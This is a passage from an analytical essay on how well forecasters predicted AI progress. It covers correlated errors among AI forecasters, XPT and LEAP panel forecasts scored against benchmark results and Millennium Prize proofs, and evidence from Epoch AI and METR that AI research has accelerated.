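Accurate models can still make correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

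That figure probably overstates the problem. Spiro defines the error as the probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so an event that surprises everyone adds to everyone's error. Suppose each event has a true chance of 30%, and two forecasters estimate it with independent errors of 10 percentage points. The outcomes add 0.21 to the variance of each forecaster's total error, and the forecaster's own error adds 0.01, so the two total errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.22, or 0.95. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but these come from earlier research on different questions.

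Tests with fixed answers avoid this complication and still show shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they were from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%.

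Some AI models do improve an ensemble. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried all 101 allowed ways of dividing five forecasts among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. The best mix took two forecasts from a model they had fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They scored each mix on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points because its forecasts differed most from the others. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, since each could largely replace the other.

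These gains are small and probably somewhat inflated, because Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on. But the general lesson agrees with Wilson's results, in which the top ten bots nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

If an ensemble already includes human forecasts or market prices, the test is instead whether AI forecasts add any information to them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, reports that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench the models added almost nothing to prediction-market prices, while superforecasters added much more in the one round available for them. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecasting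 company whose founder reported turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, which would be hard to do by copying prices. The results may differ because the company used a specialized system, but people whose systems lost money are also less likely to talk about it.

It is also unclear how AI members behave after a break. In the company's article, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that when data are sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition." Human forecasters learn from the past too, and AI systems that search the news can take in recent changes. But models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistake when that text goes out of date. Neither Spiro nor Aitchison and colleagues examined questions about recent breaks separately.

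Forecasters can at least check what information a new member uses. An AI system that started from the polling average in 2026 would have inherited most of the polls' error, even if it had a good record. To correct that error, it would have needed to weigh evidence that the polls largely missed, such as how much more Democratic Virginia's electorate was in 2025 than in 2024.

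## AI capability forecasts scored against results

AI systems may now forecast as well as skilled humans, but people have done badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. Since 2022, researchers have asked several large groups to predict how well AI would do on particular tests by certain dates. The researchers combined dozens or hundreds of forecasts each time, and AI still reached many of the predicted scores years early.

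### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts went through four stages of discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The questions mainly concerned threats to humanity, but some asked how AI would do on standard tests.

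By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that actually occurred:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
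| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups thought this much progress unlikely. The average probability was 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts.

The experts' lead over the superforecasters is only weak evidence that they forecast better, because one cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, probably drove all four results. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Together they probably provide little more evidence than a single question would, and the ratio on a typical one of the four was only about 3.

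Over all 38 questions, the median forecast was, as usual, more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. But individuals did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, and the median didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. The median forecast therefore did too.

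### The expert panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For most questions, each person gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and the headline figure is the median of the experts' medians.

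Murphy and colleagues also estimated the panel's overall uncertainty by fitting a probability distribution to each expert's three numbers and pooling the distributions. Disagreement between experts made up 51% of the variation and experts' individual uncertainty made up 49%, so a typical expert's range left out about half of the panel's uncertainty.

AI has already overtaken several of the panel's forecasts, or nearly so:

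| Measure | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 | September 2026 |

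FrontierMath consists of problems that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

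Epoch AI, the research group that maintains FrontierMath, has revised the problem set, and OpenAI, which funded it, has exclusive access to some of the problems. This might have inflated some scores, but it probably doesn't explain a 54-point rise in nine months. AI has since also solved open problems, whose answers no company could have had in advance.

The evidence that experts underestimated AI on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, rests partly on a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. But a reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the four leading models had each solved one. The 95% confidence interval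 for GPT-5.2's score is about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is above the 14% that the median expert had forecast for 2026, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures it on software tasks. When the panel forecast it in April and May 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd says the record reached three hours in April. In October, Todd's earlier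 forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year looked on track.

One widely quoted finding from the panel was wrong as first published. The November 2025 report said the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% probability. But the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled each of three scenarios. A predicted vote share is not a probability, just as a forecast that Joe Biden would get about 54% of the two-party vote in 2020 did not mean he had a 54% chance of winning. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% for the rapid scenario if they expected some colleagues to see it differently. After critics raised the problem online, the institute reworded the finding to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The medians in the table above don't depend on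 this question.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven math problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025, mathematicians had solved one. AI researchers expected AI to take decades to solve a problem of this kind.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In December 2024 it asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize class was about 2054.

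That year depends on how analysts combined the survey answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents to the earlier surveys gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves, and both steps required judgement. Suppose three researchers give probabilities of 60%, 50% and 5% that AI will reach some milestone by 2040. Their median probability is 50%, which makes 2040 the median year. Their average is 38%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a later year. Such choices can move an estimate by years, but they are unlikely to explain most of a miss of nearly three decades.

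The LEAP panel was more optimistic but still greatly underestimated the pace of progress. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts surveyed in August and September 2025 estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Individual experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave at least 50% by 2030. But superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave broadly similar answers as groups, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the error.

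Many of the pessimists argued from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The first two figures almost exactly match the experts' medians, so whatever their reasoning, their near-term forecast was about what someone would get by assuming that AI would not change how fast these problems are solved.

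AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems within a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

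OpenAI's own staff were surprised. On 1 September, after rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, the company set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, for about 88 hours. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

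The result also led to a dispute over credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI had started only after hearing about their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The dispute has little bearing on how the forecasts are scored, because Buckmaster and Alpöge were also using AI and the panel's question counted substantial help from AI.

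On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In the announcement, quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge describes discovering the proof while working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

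At the base rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of two within 14 months of the survey was about one in 1,000. The two solutions are therefore much stronger evidence that the base rate no longer applied than a single event that forecasters had given a 10% chance would be.

Forecasters had some warning, because in January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind had said the company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. Optimists on the panel often cited this, while pessimists mostly ignored or dismissed it. But in June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Given this conflicting evidence, it would have been sensible to raise the probability to 30% or 40%. Near-certainty would have been hard to defend, since even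 OpenAI's own researchers, a week before they had a solution, did not expect one.

### Forecasts that did better

Not every group underestimated the pace of AI progress. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 took part. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, most worked or studied in AI and had at most five years' experience. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The combined forecast was the median of the participants' median forecasts.

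| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
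| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and many thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest a capacity for cyberattacks.

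This was an easier test than the panel's, because the forecasts covered only one year. The respondents were also unusually optimistic about AI, and most of them had an advantage in timing. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 participants forecast after that announcement. A good result for such a group doesn't show that its members have better judgement than the LEAP experts. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later.

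The same group did less well on questions about risk and revenue. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The group's average squared error on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Many respondents doubted that AI could give meaningful help to non-experts trying to create biological or chemical weapons.

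The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because the survey's starting value relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' annualised revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold, so the out-of-date figure explains less than half of the shortfall.

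AI companies' revenue kept exceeding forecasts in 2026. Todd reports that the panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario written to describe an unusually fast takeoff, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 might turn out too high.

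Forecasts for the whole economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. This is compatible with the revenue surprise, because $100 billion is about a third of one percent of US GDP. These forecasts were also easier to get right, since large economies rarely change much in two years. Forecasts of AI use at work fell between the two in accuracy. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

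### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd, who was wrong about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, gives several reasons. One is treating progress as linear when it is closer to exponential. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in six months, someone who expects another five points every six months predicts 20% a year later, while someone who expects the score to keep doubling predicts 40%.

Scores can't exceed 100%, so for higher scores it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds, the number of problems solved for each one missed. The odds on FrontierMath rose 34-fold in about a year, from about 0.02 before o3 to 0.69 at the end of 2025, when the score was 40.7%. Another year of the same growth would give odds of 23, or a score of 96%. The actual score had already reached 94% by September 2026.

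But this works only if the forecaster counts the jump from o3 as part of the trend. If the trend starts just after o3, the odds rise from 0.32 to 0.69, and another year of the same growth gives a score of only 60%. So forecasters had to choose the right scale and also decide whether o3 was a one-off or typical of the new pace, which they could not tell from the FrontierMath scores alone at the end of 2025.

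Todd's second reason concerns this kind of choice. In early 2025, AI progress seemed to have sped up since 2024, and it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress followed the new trend.

Splitting the difference, like partially correcting a forecast after a suspected break, is a reasonable way to choose a single number, but that number may match neither possibility. Suppose a quantity doubles every year on the old trend and every four months on the new one. After a year it will be either 2 or 8 times as large, so a forecast of 4 or 5 will be wrong either way. If hundreds of people hedge like this, their medians will cluster in the middle, and the agreement will look like confidence in an outcome that few of them expect. A forecaster can avoid this by reporting a probability for each trend instead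 of a range around the midpoint.

In spring 2026, the LEAP panel still expected a slowdown. Its median forecast had AI's 80% time horizon growing from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Together, the two medians imply that it would double only about once every three years after 2026. Progress may well slow down, but the forecast implies that it would do so almost immediately.

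The third mistake was to assume a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Todd expected such a gap and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. Several LEAP panellists made the same argument. One mathematician wrote that gifted students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. That difference is real but mattered less than these forecasters expected, as AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and proved the Navier–Stokes result in the same month.

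Mathematics may be a special case. Some of the panel's optimists had pointed out that proofs can be checked, and a computer can check a formal proof even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. An AI system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work. In fields where testing an idea takes months in a laboratory, the gap between answering questions with known answers and making discoveries could still be wide. A forecaster who now assumes that AI will make discoveries in every field as soon as it does well on tests might be making the opposite mistake.

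Company leaders made fewer mistakes of this kind. Todd concludes that assuming their six-month predictions would come true in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. But Todd fitted this rule after the fact, and it doesn't work for everyone. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Leaders also have a reason to predict fast progress, because they need to raise money. Still, their statements contained information that was largely missing from the panel's medians.

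### Why superforecasters did worse than AI experts

Superforecasters earned their reputation on other subjects. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of them qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government tournament on geopolitical events. Many such events, like coups and wars, usually don't happen in a given year, so a forecaster who leans toward the status quo will tend to score well. This habit also helped on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, where the no-change algorithm did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

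Both groups expected too much of climate technology, but the superforecasters' caution brought them closer than the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

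This suggests that experts may have led on AI because people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, and AI happened to be the field where the optimists were right. AI experts surely also knew more about how quickly models were improving. The tournament can't separate the two explanations, because each group of experts was forecasting its own field. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, with a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups.

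The groups' views of AI have since moved closer together. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked the panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which about halved the gap. The median superforecaster now expects the 8-hour time horizon in 2028, and the median expert expects it in 2030. Todd still ranks superforecasters among the groups that most underestimated recent progress, but Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed in 2025, with superforecasters expecting slightly less progress.

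People also disagree about what the superforecasters meant by their forecast. In early 2026 the institute called them the most bullish group on AI forecasting, because their median date for an AI system to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment objected that many of them expected an early win for reasons that had little to do with forecasting skill. The test includes many questions on weather, sports and finance, and with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one might eventually pass by luck. That is a fair point about what the forecast implies, but even 2028 may prove too late, given how close AI systems had come to the superforecasters' score by July 2026.

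## Changes in the measured pace of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI extend a trend line, so they depend on the slope staying the same. Todd's forecasts for 2026 were too low partly because they lay between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. Forecasters can look for a break in these trends much as they would in a series of polling errors. But they get a new data point only when a company produces a better model, and the tests that supply the data stop measuring progress once models can pass them.

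### Time horizons and the capability index

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of software tasks and giving the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve in which the model's odds of success fall by a constant factor each time task length is multiplied by a given amount. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks (odds of 4 to 1) and half of five-hour tasks (even odds). Its 80% time horizon is one hour and its 50% time horizon is five hours. Its odds fall fourfold for each fivefold increase in task length, so it should complete about 20% of 25-hour tasks. In the METR data that Epoch AI collected, the 50% time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

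Most other benchmarks give a percentage score, which stops being informative as models approach 100%. Epoch AI finds that this usually happens within one to three years. It therefore stitches many benchmarks together in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a formula similar to those that let examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates these values together. If a model has scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, those scores make it possible to compare models that have a score on only one of them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the end of 2025 the highest score was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

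### The 2024 break

Epoch AI looked for a break in this index using the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 break dates and keeping the one with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after, an increase of about 85%.

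Epoch AI compared the two fits with scores that penalize extra parameters. The Akaike criterion favoured the break by odds of 13.5 to 1, and the Bayesian criterion by 5.7 to 1. With only 17 data points, the standard small-sample correction reduces the 13.5 to about 4. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled datasets, the fit with a break had the better Akaike score about 90% of the time. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence about when or by how much.

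Time horizons also suggest a speed-up, of uncertain size:

| Measure | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, all record-setting models | 8.3 points a year before April 2024 | 15.5 points a year after |
| Epoch index, by type of model | 6 points a year for models without reasoning | 14 points a year for reasoning models |
| 50% time horizon, METR's January 2026 estimate | doubling every 7 months, 2019–2024 | doubling every 4.3 months since 2023 |
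| 50% time horizon, 2025 models only | the same | doubling every 3.5 months |

The 3.5-month figure comes from *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong. In its own search, Epoch AI estimated the speed-up in time horizons at only 40%, with a break in October 2024.

The first analysis did not test whether progress had sped up smoothly, without a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following months, then added a data point and repeated. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to all other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating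 curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. One of the eight curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date, so curves that fit the past about equally well can make enormously different predictions.

Epoch AI's first analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the break it found. By then, according to METR, the pace of progress at one company had already changed again.

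### How far the trends diverge in two years

Starting from the best results at the end of 2025, the two slopes lead to very different places:

| Assumed trend | Epoch index after two years (from 154) | 50% time horizon after one year (from 5 hours) | 50% time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (8.3 points a year, doubling every 7 months) | 171 | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Average of the two slopes | 178 | 30 hours | 177 hours |
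| New (15.5 points a year, doubling every 3.5 months) | 185 | 54 hours | 580 hours |

In 40-hour working weeks, the two-year horizons are a little over one week, about four weeks and more than 14 weeks. The 14-point difference in the index is as large as the gap between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, released that December.

The result of averaging the two trends also depends on what one averages. Averaging the growth rates, as the table does, gives 177 hours, while averaging the outcomes, 54 and 580 hours, gives 317.

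The long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra thought the trend might have sped up and set a median forecast above it, at 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecasts already looked much too conservative.

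### METR's estimate for Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, where Cotra now works, published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra did not take part in it. METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

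The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

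The baseline period lies almost entirely after the break that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, so this would be a second speed-up. If AECI behaves like the public index, Anthropic's pace would be about 29 points a year, compared with 15.5 in the previous period and 8.3 before that.

The unreleased models matter for this conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a one-off jump with the release of Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that reading much harder to defend. Outside forecasters had no access to those data points.

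METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while calling this substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Readers can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up its competitors. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, they also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

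METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question. Outsiders can partly assess the 1.9 figure, which is a measurement, but they mostly have to trust the 80%, which is an informed judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Anthropic's models for the work. It acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

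Doubling the overall pace requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra reasons that progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training compute, so if compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the whole to go twice as fast. Improving algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these count equally, research output is the square root of their product:

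output = √(labour × experiment compute)

To raise output 2.5-fold with the same experiment compute, labour must rise 2.5², or 6.25-fold. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because researchers would use up good ideas faster, making new ones harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement between the two figures is encouraging but not very strong evidence, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them and Cotra's figure depends on the assumed formula.

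### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in its *AI 2027* scenario. Averages over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which therefore weighed heavily in the mean. In October Todd put the overall pace at 70% to 90%.

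The group also used the 65% figure to reschedule the scenario. *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, and its rapid takeoff ends 32 months later, in December 2027. At 65% of the pace, those 32 months of progress would take 49, which puts the end in mid-2029. The calculation is reasonable if the pace stays at 65%, so it assumes no structural break.

The group's forecast dates moved later during 2025. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. METR had started its work at Anthropic four days before that update.

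METR's report then surprised the forecasters. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) noted that even their most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. That speed-up was also about five months ahead of the scenario that reality had been trailing. These comparisons don't contradict each other, because revenue, test scores and training compute can run behind a scenario while AI's contribution to research runs ahead of it.

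All the forecasters now expect what they call a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods:

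| Method | When it predicts a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing research speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
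| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and several rely on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's pace is unusual or AECI overstates it, the forecasts will tend to be wrong in the same direction. The staff reports may also be too optimistic, as the group acknowledges.

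The full model gives the earliest date partly because of how the group used it. They kept only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, which treats that number as exact even though METR's range is wide. Suppose a forecaster's model predicts a speed-up of 1.3, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and an outside measurement gives 1.7, with a typical error of 0.35. If both follow bell curves, the best combined estimate is about 1.4. The forecaster should go much closer to 1.7 only if the gap between the prediction and the measurement suggests that the model is wrong. The model may well be wrong here, but Lifland and colleagues looked for its mistake and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

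Some of the surprise was avoidable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. They resemble poll readers who assume the next miss will be in the same direction as the last.

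### Faster progress or a failing instrument

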